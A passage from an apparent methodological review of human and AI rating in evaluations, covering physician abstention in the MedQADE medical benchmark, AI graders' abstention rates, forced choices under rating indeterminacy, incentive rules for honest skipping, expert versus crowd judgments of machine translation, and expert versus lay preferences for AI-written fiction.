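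The paper doesn't report how many final labels are based on only one vote. If two physicians each abstained independently at the median rate, exactly one of them would abstain on about 5% of the answers in the easiest group and about 24% in the hardest. The true figures could be lower, because physicians probably abstain on the same questions, or higher, because some abstained far more often than the median.

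The tenth physician also decided about 14% of the labels outside the core, either by breaking a tie or by casting the only vote. Of the 18,000 answers outside the core, 2,770 had no majority at first, and this physician settled 2,537 of them. If someone else in that role had called 10 percentage points more of those answers correct, the models' scores would have risen by about 1.4 points on average.

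In the end, 374 of the 19,000 answers had no majority label. These were 233 answers on which the tenth physician also gave no usable vote, the 120 new ties, and 21 answers from the core. Three physicians choosing between two labels can't tie unless one of them abstains or has a rating missing, so each of the 353 unresolved answers outside the core had at least one abstention or missing rating. The 21 in the core may be ordinary splits, such as five votes against five.

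### How far the scores could move

The published score for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five models, is 66.0%. It covers the 3,720 answers with a majority label, of which about 2,455 were correct. If all 80 unresolved answers were incorrect, the score on the full set would be 2,455 out of 3,800, or 64.6%. If all 80 were correct, it would be 66.7%. The same calculation for the other models gives these ranges:

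| Model | Published score | Unresolved answers | Possible score on all 3,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 80 | 64.6% to 66.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.6% | 96 | 55.2% to 57.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 80 | 42.2% to 44.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 63 | 18.9% to 20.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.8% | 55 | 17.6% to 19.0% |

The unresolved answers can't change the order of the top three. Gemma 3 4B could overtake Qwen3-4B, but only if nearly all of its unresolved answers were correct and nearly all of Qwen's were incorrect. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the range of scores that the unresolved answers allow is narrower than the ordinary margin of error (64.4% to 67.5%). Missing answers mattered far more in Horowitz and Manski's employment survey, where 18% were missing, compared with 2% here.

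The gaps are larger on hard questions. In the hardest group, 70 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 148 answers with a majority label were correct (47.3%). Including the other 12 answers would put the score at 44% if all were wrong and 51% if all were correct. Unresolved answers are probably more like answers to hard questions than like the average answer. If 47.3% of the 80 unresolved answers were correct, the model's overall score would be 65.6%, close to the published score.

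These ranges treat every majority label as fixed, so they omit labels that the abstainers' votes could have reversed. Suppose one physician marks an answer correct and the other abstains but would have marked it incorrect. The recorded label is Correct, by one vote to none. If the second physician had voted, the tenth physician would have broken the tie. Majorities in the core can also change, for instance when four physicians vote Correct, three vote Incorrect and the three who abstain would have voted Incorrect.

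If a hypothetical 10% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels came from only one vote, and those answers were correct as often as the others, the worst-case range would widen from 64.6–66.7% to about 58–70%. Philipp and colleagues have deposited the individual ratings in an archive that is due to open when the paper is published, and anyone will then be able to count the single-vote labels.

The choice of questions probably matters more than the unresolved answers. Philipp and colleagues deliberately made the set difficult. At least one of the five models had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word on only 20% of the 3,800 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.5% on those questions and 59.2% on the rest. Raising the share of questions with a word-for-word match by 10 percentage points would add about 3.3 points to its score, more than the entire range due to unresolved answers. With a 40% share,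 it would score about 72.5%. This is also a selection effect, and Philipp and colleagues say that their scores don't estimate performance on the full collection.

### Agreement between those who felt able to judge

Philipp and colleagues measured agreement on the core questions, counting a pair of physicians only when both had judged the same answer. These pairs gave the same label 84.1% of the time, which corresponds to the kappa of 0.612 in the first section. Agreement would probably be lower if everyone had to answer. If one pair in ten included an abstention, and half of those pairs would have agreed if required to answer, agreement would drop to 80.7%.

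Excluding abstentions also affects the comparison between physicians and AI graders. Nine AI models graded the same answers under the same guidelines. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the majority of all ten physicians. Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and got an average kappa of 0.709. But Gemini 3 Flash labelled every answer, while the physicians could skip those they felt least able to judge. This probably favours the physicians slightly, and because the gap is only 0.015, it could be enough to change which scored higher.

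The AI graders had the same Abstain option but rarely used it. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, which agreed most with the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 answers, and five others abstained on at most 0.51%. Only GPT-5 Nano showed anything like the physicians' pattern, with its abstention rate rising from 0.08% on the easiest questions to 1.38% on the hardest. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained more, on 6.41% and 4.23% of answers, but they agreed least with the physicians, and Qwen's rate was highest on the easiest questions.

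The prompt may have discouraged abstention. It described each model as medically knowledgeable and then defined abstaining as a lack of medical expertise. Rare abstention isn't necessarily a fault, since a grader that is right about everything has no reason to abstain. Abstaining helps when the grader does it on answers it would have got wrong, while abstaining at random only creates work for others. Philipp and colleagues suggest testing this by plotting a grader's error rate against its coverage, meaning the share of answers it labels. If the error rate falls quickly as the grader passes its least certain answers to a physician, the abstentions are useful. They did not run this test, so the study shows how often the graders abstained but not whether they abstained on the answers they would have got wrong.

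### When both labels seem reasonable

A physician may know a subject thoroughly and still find that an answer could fairly be called either correct or incorrect. MedQADE's Abstain option wasn't meant for this case. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of making raters in this position pick one label, especially on the choice of an AI grader.

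In the first section's example, 40% of raters could call a comment either toxic or harmless. If one in five of these undecided raters picks "toxic", 38% of all raters choose "toxic" when forced to pick one label. Suppose two AI graders label the same comment many times. Grader A has the same mix of judgments as the human raters, but picks "toxic" four times in five when undecided. Grader B is never undecided, and rates the comment clearly toxic in 38% of runs and clearly harmless in the rest.

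| | Only "toxic" reasonable | Both reasonable | Only "harmless" reasonable | Picks "toxic" in a forced choice | "Toxic" is in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 40% | 30% | 38% | 70% |
| Grader A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 62% | 70% |
| Grader B | 38% | 0% | 62% | 38% | 38% |

With forced choices, grader B looks perfect and grader A is 24 points off. With response sets (all the labels a rater considers reasonable), grader A is perfect and grader B is 32 points off. If a website hides any comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic, it would hide this one based on ratings from the humans or grader A, but leave it up based on grader B's. An evaluator who had only the forced choices would have chosen grader B. More raters wouldn't help, because many different mixes of opinion produce the same 38%.

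Guerdan and colleagues tested this with nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. Choosing a grader by its forced-choice agreement with humans could yield one that performed up to 31% worse than the grader chosen by comparing response sets. The models resolved unclear cases differently. When a model picked the negative label for a summary's fluency, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive label ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

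The human side of the experiment was partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often human raters would have accepted the other label too, and tried a range of values based on what they had seen in the AI models. The 31% is therefore an estimate of the damage that can occur under plausible assumptions, and has not been measured in real raters. The remedy is to collect both kinds of rating for about 100 items and use these to correct the rest, which worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

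MedQADE ranks its AI graders by single labels, so it is open to the same problem. A grader could rank lower only because it is more lenient than the physicians on borderline answers. Philipp and colleagues reduced this risk with detailed guidelines. Their rule that vague answers are incorrect settles many borderline cases in advance. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of rule where possible, but it moves part of the decision from the raters to whoever writes the guidelines. A more forgiving rule about vague answers would have raised every model's score even if the physicians' beliefs had stayed the same.

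### Paying raters to skip honestly

Each physician in MedQADE had their own threshold for abstaining. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) devised a payment rule that gives every rater the same threshold. They designed it for paid online workers, who usually earn more by answering more questions and so have a reason to guess.

The evaluator chooses a threshold T, such as 50%, and hides a few check questions with known answers among the others. The worker can answer or skip any question without knowing which are the checks. At the end, the evaluator multiplies a starting bonus by 1/T for each check answered correctly, by 1 for each one skipped, and by 0 for each one answered wrongly. With a threshold of 50%, three checks and a starting bonus of 10 cents, each check answered correctly doubles the bonus, up to 80 cents, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

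For a worker whose chance of being right is p, answering a check multiplies the bonus on average by

p × 1/T + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

Skipping leaves the bonus unchanged, so answering raises the expected bonus only if the worker's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, T. A worker who is 90%, 60% and 40% sure of the three checks can expect 10 × 1.8 × 1.2 = 21.6 cents by answering the first two and skipping the third. Answering all three would lower this to 17.3 cents, and answering only the first would lower it to 18.

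Cancelling the whole bonus for one mistake seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou proved that no gentler rule meets their two conditions. The first is that workers should do best by answering exactly when their confidence is above T. At a confidence of exactly T, answering and skipping must then be worth the same:

payment for skipping = T × payment if right + (1 − T) × payment if wrong

The second condition is that someone whose attempted answers are all wrong gets no bonus, so a worker who gets one check wrong and skips the other gets zero. By the equation, that zero is a weighted average of what the worker would have earned by getting the other check right and by getting it wrong. Neither amount can be negative, so both must be zero. This means a worker who gets one check wrong gets no bonus even if the other is right. The same reasoning extends to any number of checks.

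Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with nine tasks ranging from labelling images to recognising speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form that paid a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 used a form with a skip option and the new bonus, and 35 used a version that also asked how sure they were. The answers workers chose to give contained far fewer errors with the skip option than with the ordinary form, at a similar or lower cost. Because the form and the payment changed together, the experiment can't separate the effect of the skip option from that of the payment. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary, partly because workers who see a payment rule for only a few minutes may not fully understand it.

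The rule would be harder to use for ratings of AI models, because it needs questions with one right answer and the evaluator has to know some of those answers beforehand. Specialists could settle a sample of answers to medical questions, but there is no known answer to whether a short story is moving. Long jobs are also a problem. With ten checks, a threshold of 50% and a maximum of 80 cents, the starting bonus is less than a tenth of a cent, and nearly all the money goes to people who make no mistakes on the checks they answer. Shah and Zhou assume that workers care only about average earnings, which is reasonable for small jobs that pay a few cents. A physician who could lose a day's pay through one error would probably skip many questions even when their confidence was above the threshold.

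### Whether raters use abstention to avoid hard items

A tired physician can press an Abstain button to avoid difficult work, and the record looks the same as if the physician didn't know the answer. Shah and Zhou's payment rule doesn't entirely prevent this, because someone who skips every question keeps the starting bonus of 10 cents. If skipping everything paid nothing, a worker who was unsure of every question would do better to guess at one, so the evaluator can't remove the bonus without undermining the rule. But the rule does keep this payment small. An alternative that adds up a separate reward for each check, with the same incentive to skip when confidence is below 50%, would pay 40 cents for skipping everything.

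A more serious weakness is that the rule makes workers honest about what they know at the moment but gives them little reason to find out more, even when a few minutes of thought might raise their confidence. Suppose a job has 30 questions, three of which are checks, and a worker could go from 40% to 80% sure of one answer by looking something up. With the payments above, looking it up would earn the worker an average of 0.6 to 2.4 cents more, depending on how they handle the other questions. Many people would skip the question instead.

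Removing the Abstain option also has a drawback, because raters who don't know the answer then have to guess. If coin tosses decided one label in ten in MedQADE, Gemini 2.5 Flash would drop from 66.0% to 64.4%, and Gemma 3 4B would rise from 17.8% to 21.0%. Guesses would narrow the gap between the two models, much as answers from people with no real opinion distort the results of an opinion survey.

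The Mechanical Turk results are also some evidence against the objection. Shah and Zhou took majority votes for every question in the five multiple-choice tasks, with 3 to 11 workers per question. The majority answers were usually more accurate when workers could skip questions, often with half the errors or fewer, even though fewer people voted on each question. The workers had evidently withheld many answers that would have been wrong. The lower error rate among attempted answers proves little, since skipping only the hard questions would also reduce it.

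Abstention could improve physicians' grading in the same way if those who abstain would otherwise have made mistakes. For example, the result is more reliable when a neurologist leaves a question about childbirth to a colleague with more experience of it. But if abstention depends mostly on temperament, the physicians who doubt themselves least end up deciding the grades of the hardest answers. MedQADE's core could help distinguish these two cases, since one could check whether the labels from each physician who abstained often matched the majority more closely than those from colleagues who rarely abstained.

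Avoidance should also be detectable. The physicians received their questions in random order, so later questions were no harder on average than earlier ones. If abstentions became more common toward the end, fatigue would be the likely reason, as Krosnick and colleagues argued about people who choose "no opinion" late in an interview. An evaluator could also ask physicians whether they abstained because they lacked expertise or because the answer could be called either correct or incorrect. Answers skipped for lack of expertise could then go to a specialist in the relevant field. In MedQADE, the same tenth physician settled the open cases whatever their subject.

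## Translations judged by crowd workers and by professional translators

Researchers in machine translation have often collected scores for the same translations from both lay and expert raters. Much of this work responds to *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, in which Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators did.

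Microsoft's researchers counted a system as reaching human parity if people's scores for its translations didn't differ significantly from their scores for human translations of the same text. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each.

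Under this definition, careless raters make parity easier to reach, because random ratings narrow the gap between translations' scores. Microsoft's raters were not rating at random. Hassan and colleagues excluded people who failed to notice deliberately damaged translations, and the remaining raters gave the public Google and Microsoft translation services scores of 54.1 and 56.0, far below the professional translation. But raters who can tell a poor translation from a good one may still miss the difference between two good ones.

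### What produced the 2018 result

In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) retested the claim on Microsoft's published data. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 299 sentences. The translators ranked the human version significantly higher than Microsoft's. The researchers, all native speakers of Chinese, also ranked it first, but the gap was little more than a third as large and could have been due to chance. They also agreed with each other less than the translators did (a kappa of 0.13, compared with 0.25). Because there were only two translators, it is hard to separate the effect of training from individual habits.

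Professional translators also found no significant difference under the original conditions, so the choice of raters can't be the whole explanation. When they compared isolated sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. A rater who sees only one sentence can easily miss inconsistencies, such as when Microsoft's system called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

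The source texts also helped Microsoft's system. About half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. The five raters found no significant difference between the human translations and Microsoft's for those sentences, but they preferred the human translations of sentences first written in Chinese.

### Four sets of ratings for the same translations

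Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger comparison at Google. They used translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which holds a yearly competition between translation systems. They took 1,418 segments (of one or more sentences each) for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English, with ten versions of each segment. People wrote three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. The researchers compared WMT's ratings with three new sets of ratings.

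| Ratings | Raters for German | Raters for Chinese | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, scale of 0 to 100 | 100 researchers and translators | 115 crowd workers | 0.47 and 0.86 |
| Crowd, scale of 0 to 6 | 276 crowd workers | 70 crowd workers | 1 |
| Professionals, scale of 0 to 6 | 6 translators | 6 translators | 3 |
| Professionals, marking errors | 6 other translators | 6 other translators | 3 |

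The last set used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the rater highlights each error and records its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity, instead of choosing an overall score. A major error, which could mislead the reader, adds 5 points. A minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it is only punctuation. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better. For example, a segment with one wrong word that changes the meaning and two awkward phrases scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

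The weight of 5 points for a major error is partly a judgement call. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose the one that best combined stable rankings with clear differences between systems. Their published averages imply that every human translation would have scored better than every machine translation at any weight in that range.

This table shows the ranks of the five human translations and three of the machines:

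| Translation | WMT | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, Human P (a paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German, Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chinese, Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese, Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese, VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
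| Chinese, THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Professional translators ranked every human translation above every machine translation with both methods. WMT's raters had ranked Human B, one of the human translations, last of the nine Chinese-to-English translations they scored.

The crowd's exact ranks for Chinese mean little, because the average scores of all ten versions were between 4.83 and 5.11. That may be why WMT's crowd workers put THUNLP eighth while Google's put it first.

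### Separating the raters from the method

Google's crowd workers and the first group of professionals used the same scale on the same segments, so comparing them isolates the effect of the raters fairly well. For German, crowd workers gave the seven machines an average of 5.0, while professionals gave them 3.7. The average for the human translations, Human A and Human B, fell only from 5.3 to 5.0, so the professionals were stricter mainly about the machines. The contrast was weaker for Chinese, where the machines dropped from 5.0 to 4.0 and the human translations from 5.1 to 4.3. Professionals rated each segment three times and crowd workers only once, but that alone wouldn't explain the machines' lower averages.

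The two groups of professionals used different methods but produced nearly identical rankings. For German, only the sixth and seventh places swapped, and for Chinese, MQM only broke a tie for fifth. Almost all of the reordering between the crowd and MQM therefore came from the change of raters. The method matters more for single segments, where the two sets of professional scores were only moderately correlated (about 0.5). Freitag and colleagues concluded that professionals using a simple scale would be good enough for a campaign like WMT. They didn't ask crowd workers to use MQM, so it's unknown whether having to mark each error would have made the crowd more careful.

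WMT's own ratings are a poorer test of expertise because they differed from the professional ratings in several other ways. WMT's raters scored different documents for different systems, so a system could score higher because its documents were easier. For Chinese, they compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese original. WMT also discarded ratings from people who failed its quality checks, which is one reason it averaged less than one rating per segment.

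Professionals also varied in severity. Among the six who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 penalty points and the harshest 6.27. This 2.8-point difference is larger than the 1.8-point gap between the average machine and the average human translation. The difference in severity didn't distort the ranking much, because each rater scored all ten versions of the documents they received. If the harshest rater had scored only the human translations and the most lenient only the machine translations, the machine translations could have ranked higher.

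### Missed errors or a taste for literal translation

Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easy to check against the original. They cite the rankings of Human P, a German translation that linguists made by rewording an existing one as much as possible. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten translations, while professional translators ranked it above every machine translation.

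Two facts weaken this evidence. WMT's researchers and translators ranked Human P last, but Google's crowd workers ranked it fifth and scored it slightly above the average machine. Human P also deserved some of its lower score, since professionals using MQM gave it 1.41 penalty points, compared with 0.75 and 0.91 for the other human translations.

It seems more likely that crowd workers miss errors. Läubli and colleagues describe an earlier study covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and changed very little when asked to correct them. People who overlook mistranslations will give nearly every fluent translation a high score, as Google's crowd workers did. An evaluator could test separately for a preference for literal translation by showing crowd workers two translations without errors, one literal and one free.

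If a crowd worker misses a mistranslation, the rating is wrong even by the worker's own standards, and a more careful rater would improve it. But if crowd workers prefer literal translations, their ratings reflect what they value, and replacing them with professionals would hide that preference. Ratings of fiction depend even more on taste because there is often no error to find.

### WMT's raters since 2020

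In 2019, before Google's study appeared, WMT switched to texts first written in the source language and let raters see the surrounding document. Läubli and colleagues note that a human translation into Czech then scored significantly higher than a system that had outscored the human translation a year earlier under the old rules.

The move to expert raters took longer. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), a paper on two automatic graders, WMT's 0-to-100 scores came mostly from non-experts from 2015 to 2023, and MQM ratings have existed for a few language pairs since 2020. In 2024 WMT introduced Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which expert raters highlight errors, mark their severity, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. ESA is quicker than MQM because raters don't have to classify each error by type.

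Raters described as "experts" may not rate carefully. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings for 497 segments from WMT's 2024 English-to-Russian test, each with one human and seven machine translations. One new group of raters used ESA, and 13 professional translators used RATE, a more detailed method developed for the study.

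| Raters | Method | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Native speakers with advanced English | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

Popov and colleagues attribute the fivefold difference between the first two rows mainly to the raters' qualifications. But the native speakers weren't required to have a language degree or translation experience. They also spent over four times as long on each segment, and their instructions included extra examples of major and minor errors. The added time and guidance may explain much of the difference.

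Some of the marked errors may be matters of taste, so raters who mark more errors are not necessarily better raters. The professional translators found 65% of the errors that the native speakers marked, and the native speakers found 52% of those that the professionals marked. Five of the six coauthors work at Yandex, whose system was one of the seven machine translation systems, but its rank barely changed between groups of raters (fifth with WMT's raters, fourth with the native speakers and fifth with the professionals).

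The Russian ratings also show how a ranking can depend on the weight given to each quality. The professionals scored accuracy and fluency separately. The human translation got 80.8 for accuracy and 87.1 for fluency, while Dubformer, the best machine system, got 83.7 and 84.1. The human translation leads by less than a tenth of a point if the two scores are weighted equally, but Dubformer leads by about half a point if accuracy counts for 60%.

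In 2025 WMT used professional annotators for all 15 language pairs in its human evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters used MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, and ESA for the other pairs. The human translation was in the top group (translations with no significant difference between them) for only six pairs. This result might be due to professionals rating in a hurry, but it can't be due to inattentive crowd workers.

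The results also varied widely by language. The human translation into Icelandic was alone in first place, 20 points ahead of the best machine, while the Russian one was in the third group. Kocmi and colleagues deliberately chose difficult texts, and different agencies translated them into different languages. A machine that beats one agency's translation might lose to a better one, so these results don't establish that machines are generally better than professional translators, even in languages where they ranked higher.

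The next results are due at the conference in November 2026. WMT (2026) plans to have people rate nearly every system, using a version of ESA that compares translations with one another, but its published plan doesn't specify the raters' qualifications. WMT also encourages translators to start from machine output, and many language pairs will have no human reference translation. In the related contest between automatic graders, any references will be machine translations that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). Without independent human translations, the 2026 round can't repeat the 2018 comparison between humans and machines, whoever the raters are.

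### Whose ratings AI graders match

How accurate an automatic metric appears can depend on which people's ratings it is compared with. Freitag and colleagues found that most of the automatic metrics submitted to WMT in 2020 matched the professionals' MQM ranking of the machine systems better than WMT's human ratings did. But the metrics were poor at ranking the human translations above the machine translations, as the professionals did. For German, the metrics' average rank correlation with MQM (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) fell from 0.64 to 0.12 when the human translations were added.

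In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 language models as graders on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human ratings that covers many tasks besides translation. The models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. This may be because the models miss the same subtle errors as lay raters, or because experts tend to get the harder rating tasks, on which the models might agree less with any rater.

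The Russian data seem to show the same pattern. A grader built on GPT-4o scored 85% on finding the errors marked by WMT's raters but only 44% on finding those marked by the professional translators. The 85% greatly overstates how well the grader matched WMT's raters, because Popov and colleagues counted a segment as fully matched if the human raters had marked no errors in it. WMT's raters marked 0.65 errors per segment on average, so at least 35% of the segments had none, and a grader that never marked anything would have scored at least 35% against them.

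Newer graders may have closed some of the gap with experts. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents ORBIT, a grader that its developers say locates translation errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. Checking such a claim requires careful expert ratings, because a grader that finds errors the human raters missed will appear to be wrong.

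## Fiction and medical answers judged by experts and by general readers

Unlike a translation, a story can't be checked against a source text, so when experts and general readers disagree about one, it is harder to say that either group is wrong. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) studied such disagreements by comparing human and AI imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway.

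The human writers were 28 people from leading US master's programmes in creative writing. They and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene to write. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o by further training a separate copy on each author's complete works.

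Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt without labels and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's own passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The 28 writers were the expert raters, but none judged their own work. The lay raters were 516 people with college degrees but no special training in writing, recruited through Prolific in the United States and Britain. Three experts and about 20 lay raters judged each pair on each question.

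### From odds ratios to percentages

Chakrabarty and colleagues report preferences as odds ratios, calculated as in the first section's 60–40 example. If p is the share of choices that went to AI, then

odds ratio = (p/(1 − p))²

and therefore

p = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio))

The table gives the share of choices that went to AI, with the odds ratio in brackets. An odds ratio of 1.87, for example, has a square root of 1.37, which gives a share of 1.37/2.37, or 58%. The figures for ordinary prompting are averages across the three models.

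| Question | AI excerpts | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Ordinary prompting | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Writing quality | Fine-tuned | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Closeness to the author's style | Ordinary prompting | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Closeness to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing over prompted AI as six- to eight-fold, but these readers chose the human text less than three times as often as the AI text. Treating an odds ratio as simple odds would also inflate the general readers' 57% to about 65%. An earlier version of the paper seems to make this mistake, since it gives 61% for an odds ratio of 1.55, when the correct figure is 55%.

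The two groups also differed on which model wrote best. With ordinary prompting, general readers chose GPT-4o's excerpts over the human ones 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. Trained readers chose Claude's 43% of the time and the other two models' only 19%. An evaluator relying on trained readers would clearly pick Claude, but general readers' slight preference for GPT-4o over Claude is within the margin of error. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well newer models write.

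### How the mix of readers changes the winner

For ordinary prompting, the study collected 450 quality judgments from trained readers and 2,850 from general readers. Together, these judgments favour AI writing by 53% to 47%. If the two groups counted equally, the result would favour human writing by 58% to 42%. Human writing is preferred overall whenever trained readers supply more than about a quarter of the judgments.

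The study's mix of readers changed enough between versions to cross that threshold. The earlier version had only 131 general readers, and its 3,840 judgments work out to eight per pair on each question, presumably from three trained and five general readers.

| Judgments per pair | Trained readers' share | Choices for prompted AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trained, 19 general (later version) | 14% | 53% |
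| 3 trained, 5 general (earlier version) | 38% | 46% |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 42% |

These figures use the later version's percentages for each group, so only the mix differs between rows. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the groups apart when they reported this comparison, but pooled them when counting the authors for whom fine-tuned AI beat the human writers on quality. That count rose from 23 of 30 in the earlier version to 28 of 30 in the later one, partly because general readers made up more of the pool.

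The general readers' preferences also changed. They chose fine-tuned AI on quality about 61% of the time in the earlier version (margin of error 56% to 65%) and 70% of the time in the later one. The excerpts were apparently the same, so the change probably came from differences in the added readers or in the procedure. The earlier version concluded that trained and general readers agreed once the AI was fine-tuned, but the later version, with 516 general readers, showed a clear 12-point gap between the groups, although both still preferred AI.

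The right mix of raters depends on what the score is for. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote their paper for a legal debate about copyright, which partly concerns whether AI books could take sales from human authors. General readers are the better guide to sales. But the researchers recruited them for having a degree and a perfect record of accepted work on Prolific, not for buying literary fiction, and these criteria don't fully support calling them "representative of the book-purchasing public". The editor of a literary magazine might learn more from the trained readers.

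Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI writing. Readers couldn't know which passages they would prefer before taking the quiz, so that can't have influenced their decision to take part. But people who enjoy such quizzes may have different tastes from other readers.

### Taste, guesswork and the missing tie option

Trained readers agreed with one another far more than general readers did. Trained readers' kappa for the quality of prompted text was 0.41, while general readers' kappa was as low as 0.08 and never above 0.26 on either question. If readers choose each excerpt equally often, a kappa of 0.41 means that two readers pick the same one about 70% of the time, and 0.08 means 54%, compared with 50% by chance.

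General readers may have varied tastes, or many of them may have guessed. Guessing can't explain why they preferred AI, because random choices pull the result toward 50%. If half of them guessed, the rest must have chosen AI about 65% of the time to produce the overall 57%. The researchers asked for a written explanation of every choice, and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had AI write the explanation. An evaluator could separate taste from guesswork by showing readers the same pair again weeks later, since people with a real preference should usually repeat their choice.

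Readers could not declare a tie in any comparison, so the 57% who chose the AI text may include many who had no preference. If 40% of all readers had no preference and 70% of those chose the AI text, perhaps because its sentences were smoother, then only 29% of all readers preferred the AI text, while 31% preferred the human text.

The instructions may have encouraged such leanings. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and didn't mention originality. A general reader who followed these instructions had good reason to choose polished AI prose. Trained readers had the same instructions but also objected, in their explanations, to sentimentality, overwrought metaphors and narrators who spell out what a scene means.

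Clichés explain a small part of the trained readers' dislike. These readers tended to reject excerpts that a detection program rated as likely to be AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, the share was about 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Well-read people probably mind clichés more because they have seen the same phrases many times.

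### What the trained readers can and can't show

The trained readers' preference for fine-tuned AI on quality is fragile. They chose it in about 156 of 270 judgments, and switching 22 of those choices would have reversed the result. If the 28 readers shared the work evenly, 22 choices is slightly more than two people's judgments. Their preference for the human text over prompted AI is much more secure, since AI's share of the choices is about 35% even at the top of the margin of error.

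The trained readers had also written for the study, which complicates their judgments. They judged writing by people from the same few programmes, who may have learned the same ideas about good prose. They had also worked from the instructions given to the AI models, which might have helped them recognise AI text, and writers have an obvious reason to want human writing to win. Their preference for fine-tuned AI doesn't rule out such loyalty, because loyalty only affects a choice when the reader can tell which text is human. The detection program flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The reversal would therefore make sense whether trained readers disliked the prose or the idea that a machine had written it. Asking trained readers who had written nothing for the study to guess each excerpt's origin would help separate these explanations.

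Each fine-tuned model supplied one excerpt, so the 2,160 quality judgments in that part of the study cover only 30 AI texts. The general readers' margin of error, from 68% to 72%, reflects differences between readers but not chance variation in the excerpts the models produced. Across all readers, 93% of choices went to AI for Cheryl Strayed, compared with 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro. The researchers used GPT-4o to correct the grammar and awkward phrasing of the fine-tuned excerpts. If nobody edited the human excerpts in this way, some of the preference for AI may be a preference for copy-edited text.

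### Medical answers rated by physicians and laypeople

Physicians can check the claims in medical answers, so expertise should matter differently than it does for fiction. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from five physicians and ten laypeople. Everyone rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 health questions from a Reddit forum, using scales from 1 to 5 and without knowing which model wrote each answer.

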